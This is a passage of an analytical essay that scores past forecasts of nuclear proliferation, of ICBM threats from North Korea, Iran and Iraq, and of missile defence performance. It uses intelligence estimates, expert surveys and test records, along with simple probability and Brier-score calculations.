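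Miller credits this improvement to learning. After the 1958 estimate, the US embassy in Sweden complained about its flat statement that Sweden was likely to build a bomb. That October the board that approved NIEs wrote a post-mortem asking embassies and intelligence collectors for better reporting. Miller also cites a "validity study" of the same estimate that the CIA produced in 1960. The improvement was concentrated in the countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958, where the Brier score fell from 0.52, far worse than answering 50 per cent every time, to 0.065.

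Other explanations for the improvement fit less well. Kennedy made nuclear proliferation a priority, but the forecasts had improved before he took office. The first American spy satellites photographed nuclear sites in China, India and Israel, but the analysts' forecasts improved most for Western Europe and Japan. The analysts also did not become vaguer, since the share of uncheckable statements was slightly higher in the 1950s.

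Miller's percentages and Kennedy's headline number can both describe the record accurately. Suppose analysts give each of ten countries a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb, and two get it. By Miller's rule the analysts were right about eight of the ten countries, and their expected total of two was exactly right. A politician who announces that "ten countries could go nuclear" has overstated the outcome fivefold. Miller's rule would also exclude Kennedy's warning, because he said only that 15 to 25 states "may" have the weapons.

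The scores somewhat overstate the analysts' accuracy. Two-thirds of the testable judgements in the 1960s were predictions that a country would not pursue nuclear weapons, and many repeated earlier ones. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgements each. The percentage also gives a mistake about Norway the same weight as one about Israel, although the consequences were very different. In June 1963 the agencies expected Israel to try to build a weapon unless outsiders deterred it. By October 1964 they thought its leaders had "probably" not yet decided, but the Wilson Center's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* points out that the basic decisions dated from 1962.

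The score for India depends on when its weapons programme began. Lavoy dates a covert programme to about 1955 or earlier, while the National Security Archive says India decided to develop a device almost ten years after the 1964 estimate. When Miller used a second set of historical dates, the overall share of correct judgements fell only to 75 per cent.

### The chance of a nuclear attack

Forecasts of how new nuclear states would affect deterrence are harder to score. In 1957 the US agencies thought the spread of nuclear weapons was unlikely to make general war much more probable, but a year later they thought it usually would. Most forecasters were calm about Sweden or West Germany getting nuclear weapons but alarmed about poorer countries, whose leaders they considered reckless. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999 and came close to a larger one in 2001–02, but neither used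 nuclear weapons. That record partly fits the forecasts of both pessimists, who had predicted such crises, and optimists, who had predicted such restraint.

Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), and 85 replied. Their median forecast was that two more countries would get nuclear weapons within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. On average, they gave a 16.4 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years and 29.2 per cent within ten. The medians were lower, at 10 and 20 per cent.

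All those deadlines have passed. North Korea announced in February 2005, while some experts were still filling in the questionnaire, that it had nuclear weapons, and it first tested one in October 2006. The correct answer to all three questions is one if North Korea counts as a new nuclear state, and zero if it doesn't. An estimate of one or two was reasonable for the five-year question. Only eight of the 77 experts who answered the ten-year question expected fewer than two, and only three of 63 did for the twenty-year question. The median twenty-year forecast was at least six times too high, even though the question was within the experts' own specialty.

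No nuclear attack took place, but this is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of the 29.2 per cent estimate, which already implied that an attack in the first decade was unlikely. If the same risk had continued for a second decade, the chance of getting through both without an attack would have been about 50 per cent. Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, joked in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the five-year estimates to hold up. His joke is too harsh on the average respondent, though fair to the nine who had put the risk at 50 per cent or more.

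Readers have also misused the figures. Lugar's summary described the risk as increasing over time, but a constant 10 per cent chance every five years compounds to 19 per cent over ten, almost exactly the median expert's answer. A 2024 paper from Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that works on defence, gives the 29.2 per cent as the chance of an attack on the United States, but Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world. The mistake matters because the paper uses the survey to discuss how much to spend on defending the country.

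Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Krepon, borrowing an idea from the political scientist Richard Betts, argues that it was pessimistic because people who study proliferation tend to be people who worry about it. Such self-selection would also help explain why independent experts in the 1960s were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies, whose analysts were assigned their topics.

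### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Defenders of the early forecasts argue that they proved wrong because they prompted governments to act against proliferation. Kennedy's alarm helped lead to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, and the Johnson administration negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Lavoy writes that proliferation slowed considerably because Johnson made it a priority.

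Policymakers clearly acted on the warnings, and some of the danger was real. Sweden ran a secret nuclear weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s. But the agencies were already predicting little proliferation in June 1963, five years before the treaty, and they were right about most countries. In 1960 they had written that European countries would hold back as long as American promises to defend them remained credible. The treaty therefore can't explain the restraint of the early 1960s, though American alliances may explain much of it.

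The case for the treaty is stronger for later decades. In a 1985 review, the agencies found that Third World leaders had weaker incentives to build a bomb than the agencies had once thought, and that the costs of building one had risen over the previous decade. The early alarm had therefore been partly mistaken, though the danger had also diminished somewhat since then.

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that the word "proliferation" misleads experts. Biologists used it for cells that multiply by dividing, and Wohlstetter applied it to nuclear weapons in April 1961. The metaphor, he argues, leads experts to think of the bomb as something that spreads by itself from country to neighbouring country, like a disease. They then remember the countries that unexpectedly built the bomb and forget those that unexpectedly renounced it. South Africa's disarmament, for instance,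 surprised intelligence agencies, which remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work.

His counts support the charge of bias. At most 39 states have ever engaged in nuclear activities that might have led to a weapon, of which ten succeeded and 28 gave up. In 1991 ten states, not counting India, had nuclear weapons on their territory, and five years later six did. Egypt's case also does not fit the idea that bombs spread by chain reaction. It abandoned its programme in the early 1970s, after losing a war to Israel and while Israel's own programme was becoming better known.

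The metaphor is a less convincing cause of the early errors. The 1957 analysts predicted a growing number of nuclear states and Healey wrote about temptation in 1960, both before Wohlstetter borrowed the term. American estimates were also most accurate while the word was catching on. Forecasters already believed that capable states would build bombs, and the word probably helped sustain that belief among outside experts, whose lists no one scored for accuracy.

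### From 2020 to 2026

More recent studies avoid predicting how many countries will get nuclear weapons. One example is *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Center for a New American Security and another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It describes seven trends that could encourage countries to seek nuclear weapons over the following 10 to 20 years, including falling trust in American protection, the rise of authoritarian leaders and the decline of arms control.

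This avoids Kennedy's mistake, but it leaves little to check. No country has acquired nuclear weapons since 2020, which is consistent with everything in the report. The individual trends are easier to judge. The report described further limits on US and Russian arsenals as unlikely, and the last treaty that capped them expired in February 2026. It examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey in detail, and in January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. It included no such case study of a European ally, but in March 2025 President Macron opened a debate on whether France's nuclear weapons should protect its European partners, because those partners had begun to doubt the United States.

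Iran shows that forecasters still need to distinguish a country's ability to build nuclear weapons from its intention to do so. In March 2025 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without one. Three months later Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. If Iran never builds a bomb, some will say the attack prevented it and others will say Iran had not decided to build one. If Iran does build one, some will say the attack persuaded it to.

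## Missile threats from North Korea, Iran and Iraq

In the 1990s American forecasters again had to judge both ability and intention when they estimated how soon North Korea, Iran and Iraq would have missiles that could reach the United States. Their three official forecasts between 1995 and 1999 ranged from about five years to not before 2010. Most of the disagreement came from wording and assumptions, not from new evidence about the missiles.

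### Three forecasts in four years

In November 1995 the intelligence agencies wrote in NIE 95-19, the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years*, that, apart from the main countries that openly had nuclear weapons, nobody "will develop or otherwise acquire" a missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states within 15 years, or by 2010. The word "will" expressed certainty.

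The analysts were less sure later in the document. They rated the likelihood of any Third World country developing an ICBM by 2010 as "low", and thought North Korea "unlikely" to master the technology. They allowed that North Korea might have a missile with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 kilometres by 2010 if its programme was more aggressive than they thought likely and moved faster than they thought possible. *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, objected that the main judgement expressed 100 per cent certainty, which the NIE's own caveats did not support. According to PBS, a review panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, nevertheless agreed that such a threat was unlikely before 2010.

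Congress had meanwhile ordered a second opinion from the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld and usually called the Rumsfeld Commission. Its nine members, who included the physicist Richard Garwin, a veteran critic of missile defences, reported unanimously in July 1998. They concluded that North Korea and Iran "would be able to inflict major destruction" on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They also warned that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years.

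The Rumsfeld Commission gave no calendar date or probability, and its *Executive Summary* (1998) uses the five-year figure for two different milestones. In the conclusions, it is the time a country needs before it can inflict major destruction, but later it is the time until a long-range missile first flies.

In September 1999, the U.S. Intelligence Community issued another forecast, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*. It projected that through 2015 the United States would "most likely" face ICBM threats from North Korea, Russia and China, "probably" from Iran and "possibly" from Iraq. Russia and China already had ICBMs, so "most likely" gives little idea of how confident the analysts were about North Korea. The report also recorded their disagreement about Iran. Some thought a first Iranian ICBM test before 2015 was very likely, some gave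 it a better than even chance, and others gave it a less than even chance.

### Why the answers differed

The 1995 analysts estimated what was likely, so they weighed each country's motives and finances as well as its engineering. The Rumsfeld Commission assessed what a country could do once it had decided to build a missile. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a country decides to build an ICBM in time, and a 90 per cent chance that it succeeds if it does. The overall probability is 18 per cent, so it would be correct both to call the missile unlikely and to warn that the country could have one within five years of deciding to build it.

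The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment*, which defended the Commission, similarly argued that the two groups had answered different questions. It accused the Clinton administration of framing the first question to minimise the threat. Gates's panel had investigated the charge of political interference and found no breach of integrity.

The forecasters also disagreed about foreign assistance. In 1995 the agencies called it "a wild card" and expected the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among exporting countries, to keep limiting it. The commissioners replied that foreign assistance "is not a wild card. It is a fact." They pointed to Russian and Chinese aid to Iran, and to North Korean sales of missiles and know-how.

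The 1995 analysts and the commissioners also disagreed about testing. The analysts considered a programme of flight tests essential and thought geography would hamper North Korea, which could not fire a long-range missile without crossing a neighbour's territory. But North Korea had already deployed the No Dong, which had a range of 1,300 kilometres, after what the commissioners believed was a single successful flight. The commissioners said that assessments limited narrowly to what analysts knew had lagged the actual programmes by two to eight years, so they openly extrapolated beyond the hard evidence.

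By 1999 the agencies had moved towards the Commission's approach. They accepted that a country might test a missile only once, and they began to date a threat from the first flight test instead of from deployment, which they acknowledged brought their projections forward by a few years. They also counted Alaska and Hawaii, which the headline judgement of 1995 had left out. Comparing the two NIEs would therefore have made the threat seem to be approaching faster than it was. Some analysts objected that emphasizing missiles countries "could" develop made implausible ones seem too credible.

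### North Korea

On 31 August 1998, six weeks after the Commission reported, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan to try to orbit a satellite. The satellite failed to reach orbit, but the rocket had a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. This was good evidence for the Commission's warning that programmes could advance undetected.

In the 1999 NIE, the agencies assessed their own forecasts of the launch. In 1994 they had expected North Korea to test both the Taepo Dong-1 and the larger Taepo Dong-2 years earlier than it did, and they had expected the larger missile to be the first with intercontinental range. They still said they had correctly projected when North Korea would have an intercontinental capability. That was generous, because the rocket's third stage had failed and North Korea had not shown that the rocket could bring a warhead back through the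 atmosphere.

Most analysts then expected North Korea to test the Taepo Dong-2 in 1999 "unless delayed for political reasons". North Korea suspended long-range tests that September during talks with Washington. It first flew the missile in July 2006, and the flight failed within a minute. The Commission had written that North Korea could test the missile within six months of a decision to do so. Because that estimate depended on a decision to test, eight years without a test did not disprove it.

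The 1995 NIE was right about North Korea for all 15 years it covered. A second Taepo Dong-2 launch, in April 2009, also failed to put a satellite in orbit, and at the end of 2010 North Korea still had no missile that could reach the contiguous states. This doesn't resolve the GAO's objection, though, because an analyst who had put the probability at 90 per cent would also have been right, and would have matched the evidence better.

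North Korea finally put a satellite into orbit in December 2012. On 4 July 2017 it tested its first ICBM, the Hwasong-14, and that November it tested the Hwasong-15, which could reach any part of the United States. It fired both almost straight up so they landed in the sea near Japan, which avoided the geographical problem that the 1995 analysts had considered important. If only an ICBM test counts, the 1999 "most likely" forecast missed by about 18 months. If the satellite launch counts, the forecast was correct, and the agencies had said that rockets able to launch satellites have inherent ICBM capabilities.

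Supporters of the Commission can therefore cite considerable evidence from North Korea, which built the missile and declared its nuclear force complete after only three ICBM flights. Many analysts trace the engine to the Soviet RD-250, which would fit the Commission's view of foreign help. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) now estimates that North Korea has ten or fewer ICBMs and expects it to have up to 50 by 2035, according to The Washington Times (2026).

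The estimate of five years from North Korea's decision to build an ICBM is harder to defend. US intelligence was already reporting work on the Taepo Dong-2 in 1994, and five years from then would have ended in 1999, well before the 2017 tests. A defender could instead count from 2012, when North Korea first paraded a mobile ICBM, which would make the estimate almost exactly right. Nobody outside North Korea knows when its leaders decided, so critics and defenders can each choose a start date that supports their view.

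### Iran and Iraq

As of early December 2026, Iran has neither tested nor deployed an ICBM. Its longest known shots came during its war with Israel and the United States that year, when it fired two missiles at the joint US-British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. One failed and defenders intercepted the other, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian engineers helping Iran develop ICBMs to target US, report claims*. An Associated Press story in Dunya News, *Iran says it has lifted its self-imposed limit on missile ranges* (2026), conflicts with this account. It describes Iran in November as having no known missile with a range above 2,000 kilometres. Even 4,000 kilometres is well short of an ICBM's range. The Commission had calculated that a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres would reach only the north-eastern part of the United States.

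The Jerusalem Post, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, also describes Russian engineers helping Iran fit the RD-250 to a space rocket. Russia was not supplying guidance or warhead shielding, and the missile was still years away. The Commission was right that Iran would get substantial foreign help. But Iran had Russian, Chinese and North Korean help in 1998 too, and 28 years later it still has no ICBM.

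The Commission was not necessarily wrong about Iran, because its main claim depended on Iran deciding to develop an ICBM, and Iran may never have made that decision. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development* reports that Iranian parliamentarians were still asking the Supreme Leader for such an order in June 2026. They would have had little reason to ask if they thought one already existed.

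However, the commissioners also wrote that in 1998 North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were already pursuing missiles to do it. If Iran had decided by then to build such a missile, the commissioners' five-year estimate ran out in 2003 and was wrong. If it hadn't, they had misjudged its priorities. A defender can reply that Iran was pursuing the technology without having decided to build the weapon, but few readers in 1998 would have drawn that distinction.

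The 1999 forecast that Iran would "probably" have an ICBM by 2015 was wrong. Iran did launch a satellite in 2009, but on a rocket much too small to serve as an ICBM. The 1995 NIE was right that Iran could not develop an ICBM in less than 15 years. The DIA's 2025 assessment is that Iran could have one by 2035 if it chooses to pursue it. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told PolitiFact (2026) that US intelligence had been putting an Iranian ICBM about a decade away since the mid-1990s. That simplifies slightly, since the 1995 NIE gave 15 years, but the projected date has kept moving later, as it did for the Soviet heavy bomber in the 1970s.

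The 1995 analysts were also right about Iraq, which they thought would need at least 15 years even with substantial foreign help. In 1999 analysts disagreed about whether Iraq was likely to test an ICBM before 2015. They all assumed that its relations with the United States would stay much the same, but the United States invaded in 2003. Inspectors then found designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres, but none in production. The Commission's ten-year estimate for Iraq was to start once the United Nations lifted its controls, but the Iraqi government fell before that happened.

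The table scores the Commission's claim twice, once as a dated forecast counted from July 1998 and once as a conditional forecast counted from a country's decision to acquire the missiles.

| Country and reading | Scored in 2003 | Scored in 2010 | Scored in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, dated | Wrong | Wrong | Right about the missile, 14 years late |
| North Korea, conditional | No verdict | Doubtful after two failed launches | Right if the decision came in about 2012 |
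| Iran, dated | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Iran, conditional | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Iraq, dated (ten years) | Not yet due | Wrong | Wrong |
| Iraq, conditional | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

### From "could" to "will"

A critic who wanted to refute the claim that a country could build an ICBM within five years of deciding to would need to show that it decided, tried in earnest and failed to do it in time. The commissioners had said that outsiders might not learn of the decision for years, so a critic could not show that it had been made. The claim was still useful, because defence planners need to know how little warning they might get, and the 1998 launch showed that it might be very little.

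Problems arose when people treated the warning as a prediction. Keeny (1998), in *The New Missile 'Threat' Gap*, observed that a country could have decided to build missiles years earlier, so readers could conclude that the missiles were almost due. Advocates of missile defence presented the report as proof of a clear and present danger. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the report "spectacularly wrong" about its principal premise, a description that is fair for Iran but too strong for North Korea. It also argues that the report's language gave the impression that a countdown had already begun. The association holds that the report helped to end the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences, which had blocked the interceptors the United States began to install in 2004.

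Opponents of missile defence had also used a forecast. Senator Arlen Specter told a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing in 1996 that some in the Clinton administration had relied on the 1995 NIE to put off a defence system. The estimate's unqualified "will" was as useful to them as "could" was to supporters of missile defence, but it also meant that anyone could check the forecast in 2010.

The analysts who disagreed about Iran in 1999 stated their forecasts better than the Commission had. They gave a named event, a deadline and a rough probability, which makes it possible to compute a Brier score for them but not for the Commission. If "very likely" means 90 per cent and "less than an even chance" means 40 per cent, the alarmed analysts scored 0.81 for Iran by 2015 and the doubters 0.16, where lower scores are better.

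Like the Commission's forecasts, more recent ones have lost their qualifications when repeated. The Washington Times reported in January 2026 that, according to the DIA, Iran "could field up to 60" ICBMs by 2035, and a sentence later that it "will field 60". The newspaper left out the agency's condition that Iran would first have to choose to build them. On 24 February, as part of his case for a possible attack, President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Sources familiar with the intelligence told Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) that the assessment, with its 2035 date, had not changed. By the end of that week the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

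## Missile defence: whether it would work and what rivals would do

When the United States put its first homeland interceptors into silos in Alaska in 2004, officials had been promising a defence against ICBMs for more than forty years. Critics usually doubted that such a defence would work, and they predicted that rivals would build more missiles to get through it.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes three stages of flight at which a defence can attack a missile. In the boost phase, an ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. It then falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. The midcourse phase gives the defender the most time, but a light balloon in a vacuum follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can release decoys that the defence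 can't tell from the warhead.

### From Nike-X to Safeguard

In 1961 Richard Morse, the Army's research director, told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a plan to destroy Soviet warheads with nuclear-armed interceptors. The Army then developed Nike-X, which added a short-range interceptor, Sprint, to a long-range one, Spartan. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* quotes Army Secretary Stanley Resor as saying of Nike-X in 1966 that "all major engineering problems have been solved".

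Resor was right about the parts, since the Army built both interceptors and they flew. The harder problem was whether the radars would work during a nuclear battle. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up creates a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and radars struggle to track anything inside or behind it. The defenders' own interceptors would have created clouds of charged gas. Pentagon researchers had found in 1963 that even much thinner clouds caused average tracking errors of 4 kilometres at the radio frequencies that long-range warning radars still use.

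In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a thin nationwide defence against China's future ICBMs. Two years later the Nixon administration turned it into Safeguard, which was meant to protect American Minuteman missile silos from a Soviet first strike. Congress then argued about whether the silos needed protecting. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a quarter of the Minutemen would survive even a heavy attack. Wohlstetter, by then at the University of Chicago, put the figure at about 5 per cent.

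A fairly small difference in assumed missile accuracy can produce the gap between the two figures. If the attacker aims two warheads at every silo, a quarter of the silos survive when each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, and 5 per cent survive when it has a 78 per cent chance. Under the scattered-shot formula used for the 1957 odds of destroying a silo, reducing the median miss distance by about a third raises the chance from 50 to 78 per cent. Nobody in Washington knew the future accuracy of Soviet missiles that precisely.

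Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, a professional body for analysts who apply mathematics to military and business decisions, to investigate how the experts had behaved. Its committee largely took Wohlstetter's side on the calculation and criticised the work of Safeguard's opponents. The report filled the whole September 1971 issue of the society's journal, according to *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*. Five of the 12 members of the society's council objected to the society acting as a kind of court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) pointed out that several former presidential science advisers had opposed Safeguard.

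The committee could check the arithmetic, but the forecast also depended on what the Soviet Union would build. Time's *An ABM Primer* quoted three critics who listed what a first strike would require, including extraordinarily accurate missiles, a way to hit bombers and silos together, and an effective defence against submarines. They thought the Soviets were unlikely to achieve any of these. Wohlstetter replied that the United States had to assume the Soviets could eventually do whatever Americans could. The critics' forecast was more accurate. The predicted window of vulnerability never opened, and the Soviet navy never found a reliable way to track American missile submarines.

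The Army finished one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it in February 1976 because of the cost and doubts that it could cope with a large attack. The closure shows that officials no longer thought Safeguard was worth the money, but it doesn't show that the interceptors would have missed, since they were never used against an enemy warhead.

### Lasers in space

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. Much of the early enthusiasm for his Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was for lasers and particle beams, which could in principle reach a missile during the few minutes when its engines are firing. The American Physical Society, the country's main organisation of physicists, asked a 17-member group to assess these weapons.

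The group's report, the American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, published in April 1987, compared what existing machines could do with what a defence would need. Excimer lasers, which emit ultraviolet light, had produced about 10 kilojoules per pulse. A ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, ten thousand times as much. The best chemical lasers had exceeded 200 kilowatts but needed at least a hundred times more power, and atomic iodine lasers needed a hundred thousand times more. The physicists estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research before an informed decision about such weapons was possible.

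The panel wrote that there was too little information to decide whether the improvements were possible, and it did not forecast that lasers would fail. A 1987 press report in the Reagan Library (2025) nevertheless said the panel had concluded space-based lasers "would not be feasible".

Supporters of the programme attacked the study at once. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) argued that the physicists had not substantiated their timetable, and that a study of beam weapons couldn't discredit the whole programme. The second objection was fair, because the physicists had not reviewed interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it. But the physicists were right about the timetable, since nearly forty years later no country has a laser in orbit that can destroy ballistic missiles. Their forecast of "a decade or more" was easy to satisfy, but the programme's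 supporters disputed it.

The forecast for interceptors that would destroy missiles by colliding with them was no more accurate. The same press report described a plan for 7,000 to 10,000 of them in orbit, with a decision to start deploying in the early to mid-1990s. The United States never built the later version, Brilliant Pebbles (Wright, 2026, *Space-based Missile Defense*). The Soviet Union had collapsed by the time the programme ended, so its end is poor evidence about whether the interceptors would have worked.

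### Four shots at one warhead

The current homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into a warhead in space. To meet a presidential deadline of 2004, the Pentagon exempted the system from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them and fielded most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test.

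Between 1999 and 2024 the US Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests, or 55 per cent, by the American Physical Society's count. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency claims one more success. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* traces the difference to a test in which the interceptor struck a glancing blow. The Pentagon's testing director scored it as "a hit, but not a kill". Supporters often quote a higher success rate. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* gives 88 successes in 107 attempts, or 82 per cent, but that includes systems such as Patriot that defend against shorter-range missiles.

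Suppose the defence fires four interceptors at one warhead and each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting, whatever the others do. The chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or 4 per cent, so the warhead is stopped 96 per cent of the time. Against ten warheads the defence needs 40 of its 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all ten is 0.96¹⁰, or 66 per cent, which leaves a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city if the warheads are nuclear.

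These calculations assume that each miss has its own cause. Four interceptors with the same design flaw, or four that all chase the same decoy, are little more likely to stop a warhead than one. The table shows what happens when misses share a cause.

| Assumption | One warhead stopped | All ten stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent shots at each warhead | 96% | 66% |
| As above, plus a 20% chance of one flaw that defeats every interceptor | 77% | 53% |
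| As in the first row, plus a 20% chance for each warhead that the defence mistakes it for a decoy | 77% | 7% |
| One perfect decoy with each warhead, so two shots at every object | 80% | 10% |

The second and third rows add the shared failure to the misses seen in tests, which is reasonable because the tests left out realistic decoys. If a shared flaw had already caused some of those misses, the results would be 79 per cent for one warhead and 73 per cent for all ten. The figure for all ten is higher than 66 per cent because failures with a shared cause happen together, and so on fewer occasions. Extra interceptors would still add less than the simple calculation suggests.

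The 55 per cent figure is also uncertain because it comes from only twenty tests. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 77 per cent. Even if every shot were independent, the chance of stopping all ten warheads could be anywhere from 8 to 97 per cent.

The tests were also easier than an attack would be. Only two tests used targets of ICBM range. In every successful test, the agency timed the launch so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. They have never fired the system against several attacking missiles at once.

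The Missile Defense Agency disputes the physicists' verdict. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported its objections to an earlier edition of their study. The Pentagon's testing office has concluded that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, which is compatible with the physicists' view that it may have some capability against the simplest threats. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what decoys North Korea has. US intelligence forecast in 1999 that countries such as North Korea would have simple balloon decoys by the time they flight-tested ICBMs, but the public cannot check whether the forecast was right.

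### Results in war

Defences against shorter-range missiles have a much longer combat record, which began badly. During the 1991 Gulf War the US Army rushed its Patriot system to Israel and Saudi Arabia to stop Iraqi Scud missiles, and early reports described many successes. A congressional investigation later found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds. In November 2017 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia fired five interceptors at a missile launched from Yemen, but the warhead flew past the interceptors and exploded at Riyadh's airport.

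Missile defences performed far better in April 2024. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and roughly half failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed too far away for observers to count. The American Physical Society therefore estimates that Israeli and American defences intercepted 60 to 80 per cent. Iran had given warning, which let five countries prepare.

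Later figures from the Gulf are harder to use. An official of the six-state Gulf Cooperation Council said in June 2026 that its members had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Calculating an interception rate would also require the number that got through, with separate counts for missiles and for slow drones, which are easier to shoot down. The claims of 1991 are a good reason to wait for an independent count.

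Defenders' biggest difficulty in Ukraine and the Gulf in 2026 has been the supply of interceptors. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes Ukraine searching for interceptors against nightly Russian ballistic missile attacks while the Iran war drained American and Gulf stocks. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes how Iran mixed drones with advanced missiles as American interceptors ran short. Forecasts about missile defence usually concern the chance that a shot hits, but in a long war a defence with a good hit rate can still fail because it runs out of interceptors.

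The success of short-range defences shows that the forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s who thought hitting a missile with a missile was hopeless were wrong, but it does not vindicate the promises about ICBMs. An ICBM warhead arrives at more than 7 kilometres a second, over twice the speed of the missiles Iran fired in 2024. Patriot and several of Israel's systems also fight inside the atmosphere, where air drag strips away light decoys. A miss is also far worse when the warhead is nuclear. When ten conventional warheads got through to Israeli air bases, the damage was small and people reasonably called the defence a success. At the same interception rate, ten nuclear warheads on cities would have been a catastrophe.

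### After the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small missile defences, so that neither would need to keep adding missiles to overcome the other's defences. The United States withdrew in June 2002 to build the homeland system. Critics predicted an arms race, while the Bush administration argued that a defence against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea threatened nobody else.

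For about a decade the administration looked right. In May 2002 it signed a treaty with Russia to cut deployed warheads by about two-thirds. The American stockpile fell from more than 10,000 warheads in 2002 to about 5,000 in 2010, and Russia's shrank as well. In 2010 the two countries also signed New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

One quick reaction does not show up in the totals. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to ban land-based missiles with several warheads. The treaty had never come into force, so Russia was abandoning a promise rather than an existing limit. But it kept these missiles, which do the most to encourage a first strike.

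Later events strengthened the critics' case. In March 2018 President Putin presented new weapons as an answer to American missile defence. They included a hypersonic glider, a heavy ICBM called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. In 2019 James Miller, a former senior Pentagon official, forecast that American plans for hundreds more interceptors would lead China's arsenal "to grow substantially" and Russia to resist going below New START's limits. In 2021 researchers found China building hundreds of new missile silos. China's stockpile has roughly doubled since Miller's forecast, from about 300 warheads to about 600 in 2025, and Russia and the United States have not agreed any further cuts.

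The critics' 2002 forecast of an arms race would have looked wrong in 2010, but today it looks at least partly right. The American Physical Society writes that the arms-race effects of defences are immediate, which doesn't fit the years from 2002 to 2010. Its account of weapons planning fits the record better. New weapons take a decade or more to develop, and planners must guess what the other side will have 20 years ahead, so they assume the worst. Forecasts of how a rival will respond should therefore have a horizon of 15 or 20 years, and the critics' forecast would have been easier to judge if it had stated one.

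A worst-case planner in Beijing would have good reason to worry about American missile defence despite its mediocre test record. Suppose China has 100 single-warhead ICBMs and an American first strike destroys 90. If each interceptor has an independent 55 per cent chance of success, the Americans have a two-in-three chance of stopping all ten remaining missiles. If China has 400 missiles and the strike again destroys 90 per cent, 40 survive. The Americans then have about one interceptor for each, and their chance of stopping them all is almost zero. Building more missiles would therefore protect China's ability to retaliate whether or not the interceptors work.

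But missile defence can't be the whole explanation. The planner in the same calculation also worries about the first strike that destroys the 90, and more silos are a sensible answer to that even if the United States has no interceptors. China has also grown much richer, has prepared for a possible war over Taiwan, and may want an arsenal befitting a great power. Russia needed to replace its ageing Soviet heavy missiles anyway, which is much of the reason it developed Sarmat.

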